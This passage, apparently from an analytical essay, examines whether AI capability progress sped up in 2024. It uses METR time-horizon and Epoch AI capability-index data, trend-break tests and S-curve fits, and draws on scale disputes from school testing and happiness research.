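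Ord noted that an infinite horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's collection. Strictly, a 50% horizon would be infinite even if the system only succeeded more than half the time at every task length. Ord adds that other systems could still be much more capable even at those tasks, by solving harder problems or by using far less computing power. The argument from infinity therefore shows that the measure must depart from its exponential trend if AI gets good enough, but not that intelligence would be exploding when it does.

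The meaning of a very long horizon is also unclear. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas people who work on something for months usually work with others. METR asks whether a system with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback, or with none at all. The measure cannot distinguish these cases because no task in the collection involves repeated exchanges with a person.

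### At the end of the ruler

To estimate a system's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the system can do and others that it can't. The longest task in the present collection takes about 30 hours, and once a system solves many of the hardest tasks, the collection no longer puts a firm upper limit on the estimate. The margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed an estimate of about 14 hours to 8 or 20.

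At this end of the range, choices that once hardly mattered can change how fast AI seems to be improving. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had made the slopes too gentle. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and older ones by less, which removed part of the apparent acceleration. Leaving out tasks that are publicly available online cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7, mainly because the model did very well on five public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic said it hadn't trained the model on them.

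Errors in the human times probably make the leading systems' horizons too long. About 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three of METR's best estimate of the true length, and 80% of the researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. With errors this large, the tasks listed as longest probably rank there partly because their times were overestimated. METR's rough correction would lower the leading systems' horizons by about 30%, but the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%. If this bias affects only the newest systems, it will look like acceleration.

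Longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one timed attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers could take weeks off from their jobs to attempt such a task. Since May 2026, METR has marked all horizons above 16 hours as unreliable.

The margin of error for Opus 4.6 is wide enough to support very different conclusions about the speed of progress, even if the 293-minute estimate for Opus 4.5 were exact. The central estimate of 719 minutes is about 2.5 times the Opus 4.5 horizon. At the bottom of the margin, 5 hours, the horizon barely grew. At the top, 66 hours, it grew more than thirteenfold, to over twice the length of the longest task in the collection.

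## Fitting a trend and testing whether its slope has changed

People who agree on a scale and a baseline can still disagree about whether progress sped up, because they may choose different models to include, different starting dates and different kinds of line to fit. These choices matter a lot when judging whether AI progress sped up in 2024. To set aside the question of scale for now, we treat ECI points as equal steps and plot METR's time horizons on a logarithmic axis, where a constant doubling time gives a straight line.

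### Which models to keep

Most analysts keep only the models that set a record when they came out, because they want to know about the frontier. That leaves very few points. When Epoch AI first searched the ECI for a change of slope, it had 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, and only 17 of them had set a record.

Record-setting scores also tend to be slightly too high, because a model is more likely to set a record if its score is too high by chance. This bias grows with the number of models. Suppose every model released in a year has the same true ability and the scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the highest of five scores will be 2.3 points too high, and the highest of twenty will be 3.7 points too high. If developers went from five releases a year to twenty, the record would rise by an average of 1.4 points without any model being better.

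You can instead record the best available score each day, but the frequency of releases also affects this record, in a different way. If ability rises by 12 points a year and developers release one model a year, the best available model is on average 6 points behind what they could release. With monthly releases, it is on average half a point behind. Switching from yearly to monthly releases would therefore add 5.5 points to the record, which would look like a burst of progress.

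In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways and reached the same main conclusions each time. The four versions used record-setting models, the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the best score on each day, and a daily series that joined successive records with straight lines instead of keeping the score flat until the next release. The daily versions have hundreds of rows but contain no more information than the few releases they are based on, so a standard significance test that treated each day as a new observation would greatly overstate the certainty of the result.

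### Where to start

The starting date can change the answer more than the choice of models does. The table gives the horizon's doubling time in days, from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks.

| Models released since | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 | 196.5 |
| 2023 | 165.3 | 130.8 |
| 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 |

Extrapolating from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours in November 2025 puts the frontier at the end of 2026 at roughly 20 hours using the top row of the new figures, 40 using the middle row and 115 using the bottom row. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* made this forecast by starting from the long-run trend, which implied a little under 20 hours, and raising the guess to 24 in case the recent trend was faster. A month later, the guess already seemed too low.

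A single speed-up in 2024 would make the numbers in each column shrink, because a later start leaves out more of the slow early years. The shrinking therefore doesn't show that doublings keep getting quicker.

Estimated doubling times also depend on the tasks. For models released since 2023, METR's new collection of tasks shortened the estimate by about a fifth. It lowered the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Both changes steepened the fitted line. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The old and new estimates for the whole period agree closely, partly because both use the old horizons for models from before 2023, which METR didn't retest.

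METR's March 2026 correction affected the trend less than its size suggests. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that the mistake had tended to raise the 50% horizons of strong systems and lower those of weak ones, which steepened the line. But a 20% cut is only a third of a doubling, and at 89 days per doubling the horizon doubles about eight times in two years, so the correction would slow a two-year trend by a few per cent. Over the last six months, which contain only two doublings, the same cut could slow the trend by a sixth.

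Newer estimates of the doubling time are close to the January ones. Poleg, who charts METR's results file, gives about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023, using data up to April 2026. METR added its latest horizon on 8 May, and it can't tell from its present tasks whether the pace has changed since then, because of the 16-hour limit.

Choosing 2024 as the start because the line seems to bend there is a form of cherry-picking, but later models provide a fair test of this particular claim. METR suggested a speed-up in its first report, in March 2025, when, as *METR time horizons now 10x year* points out, only six data points supported it. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.5 that November, the horizon on the new tasks rose from 60 to 320 minutes, doubling every 113 days on average. Had it doubled every seven months, it would have reached only about 146 minutes. Both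 horizons have wide margins of error, so the comparison isn't decisive, but it doesn't rely on the data that prompted the claim.

### Searching for a break

Without a date fixed in advance, the usual method is to try many. The Chow test compares one straight line through all the points with separate lines before and after a given date. If RSS₁ is the sum of squared errors around the single line, RSS₂ the sum around the two lines and n the number of points, then

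F = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂)/2] / [RSS₂/(n − 4)]

A large F means the second line removes more error than chance normally would. The usual threshold for F assumes the analyst chose one date beforehand. Suppose the analyst instead tries ten dates, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the ten tests were independent, at least one would pass about 40% of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

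A proper test repeats the whole search on many simulated records with no break and counts how often F is at least as large as in the real record. Ho and colleagues found an acceleration in 38% of simulated records in which capability rose steadily. In the real record, they found a break in April 2024, when yearly progress went from 0.352 to 0.689 of their units, or from about 8 to 16 points on today's ECI. The new rate was 1.95 times the old one, just short of the doubling they had used as a threshold.

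Epoch AI's search on the later ECI data required the two lines to meet. It tried 5,000 dates and found the best fit with a break on 8 April 2024, when the slope went from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. To decide whether the break was worth adding, Epoch used two scores that penalise extra parameters. One of them, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), is, up to a constant,

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

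where k is the number of parameters and a lower score is better. The straight line scored 50.4 and the line with a break 47.0. With 17 points, every extra parameter costs ln 17, or about 2.8. Epoch counted the break date as one parameter, but a date picked from thousands of candidates can reduce the error by luck more than an ordinary parameter can. If one charged for it as two parameters, the advantage would shrink from 3.4 to 0.6, and if one charged for it as three, the straight line would win.

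Epoch also resampled the 17 points 2,000 times, and the line with a break had the better BIC in about 80% of the samples. This shows that the bend doesn't depend on one or two models. It doesn't measure how often a steady trend would produce such a bend by chance, because every sample is drawn from data that already contain the bend.

The redrawn data gave a speed-up of between 1.3 and 3.1 times and a break between March 2023 and August 2024. The usual explanation for the speed-up is reasoning models, but the first of those came out in September 2024, after that whole range. However, requiring the lines to meet can move the break. On Epoch AI's latest figures, the trend for non-reasoning models had reached 132.6 by the day the first reasoning models appeared, and the trend for reasoning models started at 137.3. Extended backwards, the reasoning trend crosses the non-reasoning trend in about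 February 2024. A method that can't represent a jump in September would have to put a bend several months earlier, so reasoning models could have caused the speed-up even though the estimated break is in April.

A search for one break also finds only the largest. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests AI systems' taste in experimental research, ran a Chow test at every release date with at least three models on each side and found a break in December 2025. That result is not evidence against a smaller break in 2024. To calculate the margin of error for the new doubling time, the researchers chose the break date again in every random draw, which is better than treating the date as known.

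### Eight curves and a test of their forecasts

Progress could have sped up gradually, instead of following a straight line or bending at one point. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI compared eight curves on each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML.

| Curve | Gain per year |
|---|---|
| Straight line | Constant |
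| Reasoning split | Constant, with separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
| Line with at most one break | Constant on each side of the break |
| Log-augmented line | Grows, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | Grows by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Grows as a power of time |
| Exponential | Grows by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbola | Grows without limit as a certain date approaches |

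For the horizons, which were already logarithms, an exponential means that the doublings themselves keep speeding up.

Like Nguyen and Fithian, Epoch judged its curves on data it had held back, in this case later models. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and measured the curve's errors in predicting later ones. It then added the next model, refitted the curves, and repeated this to the end of the record. Before comparing the curves, Epoch chose the average error over the next six months as its main criterion.

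Testing a model on data left out of the fit can show whether extra parameters make its predictions worse. In a study of its own method, METR left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted the results. The predictions were worse with the usual separate slope for each system's success curve than with a single slope shared by all systems.

On the ECI, the METR horizons and the mathematics index, Epoch found strong evidence that progress since 2023 had been faster than a single straight line would predict. Fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best across the three measures. This fit showed a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by progress two to three times as fast as that of non-reasoning models. Epoch tested the ranking by dropping single models, or a tenth of the daily data at a time, and checking whether another curve then predicted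 best. Several other accelerating curves did well enough that Epoch couldn't give a precise growth rate.

On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch suggests this may be because WeirdML allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't concentrated on in recent training. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of slope hard to detect.

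The forecasting test is clearly better than measuring fit, but the winning curve benefited somewhat from hindsight. Nobody listing candidate curves in June 2024 would have included separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, because the first reasoning model came out three months later. The test shows that the split is useful once it is known, but not that a forecaster could have seen the change coming or could see the next one. The "reasoning" label is also approximate, since in the same months developers were making heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and using more computing power for each answer.

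The choice of curves also limits what the test can detect. Epoch constrained the five smooth curves so that they could only speed up, and only the two curves made of separate straight lines could have represented a slowdown. None of the eight curves levels off. These choices are reasonable for testing whether progress accelerated, but the test can't show whether progress is about to flatten.

### One step up or continuing acceleration

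Epoch AI's latest figures support the claim that progress sped up in 2024, but not the claim that it is still speeding up. The frontier's rise since September 2024, which Epoch measured at 14 points a year using data from 1 September 2026, follows a straight line. If the acceleration had continued, the rise should have been faster in the second half of that period than in the first. The record rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

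Epoch's estimate of 15.5 points from data up to December 2025 doesn't mean that progress has slowed since then, because the two analyses used different versions of the index, different starting dates and different kinds of trend line, and the earlier margin of error ran from 13 to 18. Claude Fable 5's record was still unbeaten when Epoch's data ended in mid-August, but that doesn't necessarily mean a slowdown either, since o1's record had stood for more than three months without one.

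A trend with a margin of error makes it possible to say in advance what would count as a change. If the current trend continues, Epoch expects a model that sets a record on 1 January 2027 to score about 170, with a 90% chance of a score between 166 and 176. A record well above that range would be a reason to suspect a second acceleration. But someone who refits the line after every release can always find a recent stretch that looks fast.

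### The S-curve hypothesis

METR's critics have drawn a very different curve through its data. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, the latest from November 2025:

h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here h is the horizon in minutes, d is the release date, σ is the logistic curve and γ is the ceiling. δ₁ and δ₂ set the curve's steepness and position. In the best fit, the midpoint falls on 6 June 2025, and each month after that adds fewer minutes than the month before.

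The percentage growth rate of this curve is δ₁(1 − σ), which falls from the start and has halved by the midpoint. So by June 2025 the doubling time should already have doubled, but METR found that it had shrunk. The two results can come from nearly the same data because the fits weight errors differently. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes, so a 10% error on a 160-minute horizon adds 256 to the total. A prediction of one minute for GPT-2, whose horizon was about two seconds, adds less than 1, although it is wrong by a factor of 30. The S-curve therefore mainly describes the latest few models. METR minimises squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, where GPT-2 would matter far more.

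Ge and colleagues report that their S-curve fits much better than METR's exponential, with typical errors of about 5 minutes rather than 18. They concede that the comparison isn't fair, because it uses the same data they fitted the curves to and measures the kind of error their S-curve was fitted to minimise.

New models soon exceeded that curve's ceiling. An S-curve levels off at twice its height at the midpoint. The best horizons were around 100 minutes in mid-2025, the curve's midpoint, so it should have leveled off at about 200 minutes. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes, and the low end of the margin of error was 5 hours.

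Their main hypothesis is harder to dismiss. Ge and colleagues treat capability as the product of two technologies, the base model and reasoning:

h = γ₁b(1 + γ₂r)

Both b and r are S-curves over time, and r counts only for models trained to reason. In the fit, the curve for base models reaches its midpoint in November 2024 and the curve for reasoning in June 2026. As one technology levels off, the next can keep the total rising. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly staggered S-curves grows roughly exponentially until the last one levels off, though the growth rate falls each time a curve levels off. On this view, exponential progress continues only if developers keep finding new technologies as important as reasoning.

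Like Epoch's account, this version attributes recent progress to reasoning models, but its forecast of what comes next differs. Until about July 2026, its forecast is close to METR's original trend. Opus 4.6 was well above both, since doubling every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a horizon of only about three hours for February 2026. The forecasts separate after July, but the leading systems are already near or beyond the 16 hours that METR can measure reliably, so its measurements can't show which forecast is right without longer tasks.

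In its time horizon FAQ, METR answers proposals of this kind by saying that it has seen no sign of growth slowing down, and that the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. This sensitivity is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate, but it isn't evidence that there is no ceiling, and Ge and colleagues claim only that a plateau is plausible.

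*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis posted online, supports this more modest claim. Its author fitted four paths for ability over time to METR's newer data: a straight line (which means exponential growth in minutes), a quadratic, a power law, and a curve that levels off. All four fitted about equally well. The straight line reaches a horizon of 125 years in 2032 on average and the quadratic in 2029, while the curve that levels off almost never reaches it. METR suggested in reply that the results since 2019 would favour the straight line or a slightly accelerating power law. When the author added the older models, all four paths still fitted about equally well, though the smooth curves all fitted poorly around a visible kink in the record.

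### How much the measures confirm one another

Three of Epoch's four measures showed a speed-up, but this is weaker evidence than three unrelated studies would be. If n measures have errors of equal size and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, averaging them is worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent measures. With ρ = 0.5, three measures are worth 1.5, and with ρ = 0.8 they are worth 1.15. Nobody has estimated ρ for these measures, but there are good reasons to think it is high. They cover many of the same models, so if a strong model happened to come out early, all three lines would bend together. They also concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can therefore train models by rewarding correct ones.

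If o1 did unusually well on three separate sets of tasks, that is good evidence that o1 was a strong model, but much weaker evidence that the rate of progress had changed for good, since all three results come from the same release. The records since then are better evidence of a lasting change, because they kept to the faster trend line for almost two years. Shared domains are a harder problem than shared models, because testing more releases on similar tasks can't show whether other skills sped up too.

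The measures also agree less closely than a count of three out of four implies. In its earlier analysis, Epoch AI found a speed-up of about 90% on the ECI in April 2024 and 40% on METR's horizons in October. Both measures may have switched to more discriminating tests at about that time, for reasons given in earlier sections, in which case they would share an error.

WeirdML showed no speed-up, but this is only weak evidence against one because the benchmark's earlier record is short. To learn more, we would need a measure from outside programming and mathematics that goes back at least two years before the first reasoning models. Epoch says its analysis most lacks benchmarks that cover such a wide range of models.

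## Checking whether another scale would reverse the conclusion

Epoch's estimate that AI progress nearly doubled in speed in 2024 assumes that a point gained on the ECI after the bend is worth as much as one gained before it. Tests for a change of slope can't check this, because they take the scale as given. Researchers who follow children through school have the same problem, since six-year-olds and fourteen-year-olds are tested on very different questions. A practical check suggested by their disputes is to recompute the result on other scales and work out how wrong the original scale would have to be to reverse the conclusion.

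### Joining school tests on one scale

Test publishers write a test for each school grade and put all the scores on one scale, which is called vertical scaling. To link two of these tests, they usually need questions that pupils in both grades have answered, much as Epoch needs models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one.

In the 1920s, the psychologist Louis Thurstone introduced a method that assumes ability in each grade follows a bell curve and that pupils answer a question correctly whenever their ability exceeds its difficulty. Suppose 50% of first-graders answer one question correctly and 16% answer a harder one correctly. On a bell curve, the two questions are one standard deviation apart. If 69% and 50% of second-graders answer them correctly, the same questions are only half a standard deviation apart. The distance between the questions hasn't changed, so the second-graders'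 abilities must be twice as spread out. With a different assumed curve, the same percentages would give a different spread.

Item response theory replaces Thurstone's sudden step with a gradual curve and can give each question its own discrimination. Von Hippel and Hamrock (2019), in *Do Test Score Gaps Grow Before, During, or Between the School Years*, explain that doubling the discrimination of every question has the same effect on the answers as doubling every distance between ability and difficulty. If second-grade questions have twice the discrimination of first-grade ones, a method that assumes equal discrimination will make the pupils appear to have become twice as spread out.

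Changing the scale may have reversed a trend on the California Achievement Test, which switched from Thurstone's method to item response theory in 1985. Between first and eighth grade, the standard deviation of reading and mathematics scores at least doubled on the old forms but shrank on the new ones. Critics of the new scale argued that pupils in honours and remedial classes at high school must differ more than children who share a first-grade classroom. Its defenders replied that few gaps could be greater than the one between a first-grader who reads and one who doesn't know the alphabet.

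Von Hippel and Hamrock prefer item response theory because its assumptions are more realistic, and almost all publishers have adopted it. But it can have the opposite fault. Wendy Yen, who worked for the test's publisher, studied a pattern in which, as tests get harder, questions discriminate more sharply between pupils while pupils' estimated abilities bunch together. Her paper *Increasing Item Complexity* (1985) suggested that the greater complexity of harder questions might cause this shrinkage. So the change of method didn't settle whether pupils really spread out as they get older.

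The scales agree better on whether growth slows. Von Hippel and Hamrock give average reading scores on four scales, including one of Thurstone's type and two from item response theory. On all four, yearly gains after first grade become much smaller by eighth grade. The slowdown is therefore more trustworthy than any claim about the spread, although a scale other than these four might not show it.

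### One group of children, two scores

Education researchers have long asked whether the gap between richer and poorer children grows mainly during the school year or during the summer, when schools can't be responsible. A well-known study that followed about 800 children from 20 Baltimore schools, starting in 1982, reported that the gap tripled between first and ninth grade and that all the growth came in summer. The study used a Thurstone scale, and pupils also moved to a harder test form each autumn. Every estimate of summer learning, but none of school-year learning, therefore compared scores from two different forms.

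A later national study, the Early Childhood Longitudinal Study (ECLS-K), followed children who entered kindergarten in 1998. It gave them questions suited to their ability, which avoided the abrupt change of form. But at first it published only a number-right score, an estimate of how many questions in the whole pool a child would have answered correctly. Most questions were moderately difficult, so scores rose slowly at first and then quickly, as on the imaginary benchmark with most of its tasks at the middle levels. Richer children reached the fast stretch first, so they seemed to pull away from poorer children. The study later released ability scores based on item response theory, and von Hippel and Hamrock used those scores to repeat the analysis.

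| Reading in the ECLS-K | Number-right score | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain, autumn to spring of kindergarten | 11 | 0.57 |
| Average gain, autumn to spring of first grade | 25 | 0.62 |
| Change in the gap between poor and other children, first to eighth grade | +224% | −26% |
| Monthly change in that gap during the first two school years | +0.530 | −0.007 |
| Monthly change in that gap during the summer between them | +0.229 | +0.012 |

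On the number-right score, children learned more than twice as much in first grade as in kindergarten, but on the ability score their progress was nearly steady. The gap between poor and other children more than tripled by eighth grade on the first score and shrank by a quarter on the second. The gap also grew faster during school on the first score, but faster during summer on the second.

The ability score is the better of the two because it depends less on the mix of questions. But von Hippel and Hamrock acknowledge that one could replace each ability θ with e^θ, which is also the alternative to the Rasch scale. We can estimate the effect from their averages. From the start of first grade to the end of eighth, average ability rose from −0.52 to 1.30 and the gap fell from 0.255 to 0.187. For small gaps, the gap in e^θ is roughly the gap in θ multiplied by e^θ at the average, so the gap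 that shrank by a quarter in θ more than quadruples in e^θ, from 0.15 to 0.69.

The gap depends less on the choice of scale if we divide it by the standard deviation of scores in that grade. Assuming that abilities follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the gap on the exponential scale is about 0.47 standard deviations in first grade and 0.46 in eighth. On the ability score, von Hippel and Hamrock's standardised gap rises only from 0.47 to 0.49. The claim that poor children fall no further behind relative to the spread in their grade therefore holds on both scales, but claims about the absolute size of the gap don't.

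Even the better scales don't settle whether learning gaps grow faster in summer or during school. Von Hippel and Hamrock also analysed scores for more than 177,000 pupils in 14 states, from adaptive tests scaled with a Rasch model. In grades 1 to 6, the reading gap between schools with few and many poor pupils grew faster in summer on the original scale, but faster during school after they standardised the scores and corrected for measurement error. They conclude that neither schools nor summers contribute much to the gaps, most of which exist before children start school.

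### Searching for the most extreme scales

Comparing two published scores can reveal a problem but can't show how large it might be. In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3* (2013), the economists Bond and Lang searched for the rescalings that would change a result the most. Earlier studies by Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt had found that the reading gap between Black and white children was modest at the start of kindergarten and widened sharply over the next few years.

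Bond and Lang illustrate the difficulty with four children and a perfect test of three skills, which children always learn in the same order. Scores run from a (no skills) through b and c to d (all three). At first, the two Black children score a and c, and the two white children score b and c. A year later, every child has learned one more skill. If each skill counts equally, the gap between the groups' average scores stays the same. If the second skill is worth almost nothing, so that b and c are nearly equal, the gap falls from 1.15 standard deviations to zero. If the second skill is worth almost everything, the gap rises from zero to 1.15.

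They applied the same reasoning to two sets of real scores: the number-right scores of 11,414 children in the ECLS-K, and about 2,800 reading scores per grade from the Children of the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth (CNLSY). They transformed the published scores with a flexible curve, a sixth-degree polynomial, and rejected any version that changed the order of the scores. They then used a computer to search for the curves that made the gap grow as little or as much as possible between kindergarten and third grade. Each curve applied to all grades, so a given score kept the same value whatever the child's age.

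| Scale | CNLSY: kindergarten to third grade | ECLS-K: kindergarten to third grade |
|---|---|---|
| Published score | 0.25 to 0.61 | 0.40 to 0.75 |
| Least growth | 0.24 to 0.06 | 0.46 to 0.51 |
| Most growth | 0.05 to 0.63 | 0.11 to 0.75 |
| Best prediction | 0.24 to 0.19 | 0.47 to 0.73 |

In the CNLSY, the change in the gap could be anything from a fall of 0.18 standard deviations to a rise of 0.58, so the order of the scores alone doesn't show whether Black children caught up or fell behind. In the ECLS-K, the gap grew on every scale Bond and Lang found, by between 0.05 and 0.64 standard deviations. They point out that curves their polynomial can't produce could widen these ranges.

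The extreme scales look strange. The one that makes the ECLS-K gap grow most, for example, puts most kindergartners at nearly the same level and a few advanced readers far above them. Bond and Lang reply that this isn't absurd, because most children start kindergarten with few of the tested skills, and that the resulting distribution is less skewed than American incomes or wealth. Their reply shows that an odd shape isn't enough to rule out a scale, but it doesn't give a reason to use one.

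They chose the scales on which an early test best predicted a later one. The last row of the table shows the results. In the ECLS-K, this raised the correlation between kindergarten and third-grade scores from 0.54 to 0.62, and the gap grew only after first grade. In the CNLSY, the gap shrank slightly. But about 18% of the third-graders in the CNLSY scored higher than any kindergartner, and a scale chosen to suit kindergarten scores is a poor guide to spacing the scores above that range.

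Bond and Lang also recalculated the gap with the spacing of scores held fixed, giving each child the score that the same rank had earned at the start of kindergarten. The ECLS-K gap then grew from 0.40 to 0.44 by the end of first grade and 0.62 by the end of third. In the published scores, which also started at 0.40, it reached 0.49 and then 0.75. This evidence favours some widening after first grade in the ECLS-K, but it gives little support to the earlier growth and doesn't settle the CNLSY result. In a later paper, they call the limits obtained from the order of scores alone uninformative, and tie the scores to how much education people went on to get.

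Bond and Lang quote the psychologist Thorndike, who wrote in 1966 that unequal units usually do little harm in rough studies of how two things are related, but matter much more for something as fragile as a change score. Measuring acceleration requires comparing two change scores.

### The dispute over happiness

Happiness surveys usually offer a few ordered answers, such as "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy", which researchers number and average. Some go further and treat the answers as a ratio scale. Bond and Lang cite two well-known researchers who wrote that people earning $55,000 were just 9% more satisfied than people earning $25,000.

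In 2019 the same two economists published *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, which argues that such answers almost never show which of two groups is happier on average. People who choose the top answer may differ greatly in how happy they are, and the survey doesn't record by how much. A common solution is to assume that happiness follows a bell curve within each group. Suppose group A has the higher mean, μ_A, and group B the larger standard deviation, σ_B. If we replace each level of happiness H with e^(cH), the ranking of the two averages reverses once

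c > 2(μ_A − μ_B) / (σ_B² − σ_A²)

If group A has the larger spread instead, −e^(−cH) has the same effect. A reversal is therefore possible unless the spreads are exactly equal. Bond and Lang used such rescalings to reverse standard findings in nine areas of happiness research, including the claim that happiness falls until middle age and then rises.

The formula also shows how extreme the reversing scale has to be. Suppose σ_A is 1 and σ_B is 1.2. If A leads by 0.1, c only has to exceed 0.45, so each unit of happiness must be worth about 1.6 times the unit below it. If A leads by 0.5, c has to exceed 2.3, and each unit must be worth nearly ten times the one below.

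Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik made this the centre of their reply, *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* They first asked when one could reverse a result by giving the survey answers different numbers. With three answers numbered v₁, v₂ and v₃, a group's average is

v₁ + (v₂ − v₁) × (share above the lowest answer) + (v₃ − v₂) × (share giving the top answer)

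When three ordered answers are renumbered, both steps between the numbers must stay positive. If group A has a larger share than group B both above the lowest answer and at the top answer, no renumbering can give B the higher average. Now suppose 85% of A and 70% of B answer above the lowest category, while 35% of A and 40% of B give the top answer. B has the higher average only if the upper step is more than three times the lower one, because A's 15-point lead above the lowest category is three times B's 5-point lead at the top. Kaiser and Vendrik argued that people use these scales in a roughly linear way. They found that for standard results in German survey data, a reversal was either impossible by renumbering or needed an implausible scale.

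In *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes*, Chen, Oparina and colleagues (2022) proposed comparing medians instead. If A's median person is happier than B's, that stays true on every scale that preserves order.

The replies to Bond and Lang seem stronger when the question is which group reports being happier. Bond and Lang proved that averages of an unseen quantity could reverse, but many of those reversals depend on large differences hidden within a single answer, for which there is no particular evidence. Their objection is much harder to answer when the question is about the size of changes. Order alone never shows whether a rising trend is accelerating, so neither medians nor Kaiser and Vendrik's proof that some reversals are impossible can help. Shrinking the later part of the scale can always make progress appear to slow, so what matters is how much shrinking it takes.

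### Finding the break-even distortion

The check that comes out of these disputes has three steps.

1. List the scales that someone could defend without knowing which result they give. For a test, these might be the number of right answers, the log-odds from item response theory, the plain odds, and the scale that best predicts later scores.
2. Recompute the claim on each of them, using all the original data, and report every answer.
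3. Calculate how much less a later point would have to be worth than an earlier one for the acceleration to disappear, then look for evidence that the real distortion is larger or smaller.

The third step matters because nobody can list every defensible scale. It also produces a number that people who disagree about the scale can debate.

Epoch's index rose by about 8 points a year before the spring of 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Let w be the average worth of a later point, measured in earlier points. The later speed is then 15w, and the acceleration disappears when

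15w = 8, so w = 8/15 ≈ 0.53

If each later point is worth 0.75 of an earlier one, progress still sped up, from 8 to about 11 points a year. If each is worth only 0.4, progress slowed from 8 to 6. Someone who denies the acceleration therefore has to believe that a later point is worth at most slightly more than half of an earlier one.

The slopes are uncertain too. Epoch's margin of error for the speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times, so the break-even could be anywhere from 0.77 down to 0.32. If the speed-up was only 1.3 times, a distortion of less than a quarter would cancel it.

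### Is a distortion of that size plausible?

School tests give some idea of how much scales can differ. In the ECLS-K, a number-right point was worth 0.052 units of ability in kindergarten (0.57 divided by 11) and 0.025 in first grade. The later point was therefore worth about 0.48 of the earlier one, a larger distortion than would be needed to reverse the AI result. The ECI is closer to the ability score than to a raw count, but scales from item response theory can disagree with each other by about as much. On the ECLS-K ability scale, yearly growth in reading between third and fifth grade was 21% of the growth during first grade. On the Rasch scale from the 14 states, it was 41%. Different children took the two tests, so part of the difference may be real. Still, the differences are large enough that a break-even of 0.53 can't be dismissed as too extreme for a serious scale.

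The next step is to look for what could have caused the distortion, since its being possible isn't evidence that it happened. The main candidate is the sharper discrimination of newer benchmarks. For this to explain the whole acceleration, the new benchmarks would have to be 15/8, or about 1.9, times as steep as the fit estimates, which would make them about 2.8 times as steep as the older ones. Even without its penalty on extreme values, the fit put them at only about twice as steep as the older ones, so the known error seems too small to explain the whole acceleration by itself.

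A rescaling also applies to every other trend on the same chart. If later points count for only 0.53 as much as earlier ones, the 6 points a year that non-reasoning models have gained since September 2024 shrink to 3.2, compared with 8 for the whole frontier before the bend. Explaining the acceleration as a distortion of the scale therefore means accepting that progress in non-reasoning models slowed by 60%. That could have happened, but it makes the explanation less attractive.

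Another test is whether the slope changed suddenly. By the curvature formula given earlier, a smooth rescaling can bend a trend gradually, but it can't remove a sudden change of slope, because it multiplies the slopes just before and just after the change by the same number. Suppose each ECI point is worth slightly less than the one below it. For the average speeds before and after April 2024 to match, the highest point in Epoch's data to December 2025 would have to be worth only about 0.28 times as much as the lowest. Even then, the slope would jump by a factor of 15/8 in April 2024, with progress slowing both before and after. To remove the bend, the value of a point would have to drop suddenly at the level the frontier had reached that month, which could happen if a wave of new benchmarks arrived. With only 17 record-setting models, though, it's hard to tell a sudden change of slope from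 a gradual one.

Given these checks, some acceleration on the ECI's mix of tasks is more likely than none, but the figure of nearly double has much less support. The most useful new evidence would be a direct measurement of w. Researchers could take two models from before the bend and two from after it, with the models in each pair ten ECI points apart, and give all four the same broad set of jobs. They could then measure the improvement within each pair in natural units, such as the hours a person needs to correct the work. If the later pair's improvement were only about half as large as the earlier pair's, the acceleration would probably be an artefact of the scale.

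## Tying a score to time, money or computing power

Anchoring replaces a score's arbitrary unit with an outcome that has its own unit, such as hours, dollars or computing power. For example, ECI points can be measured by the hours people need to correct AI models' work.

Temperature began with arbitrary units and ended up with equal ones, but it took physicists more than two centuries to get there.

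### How temperature got equal degrees

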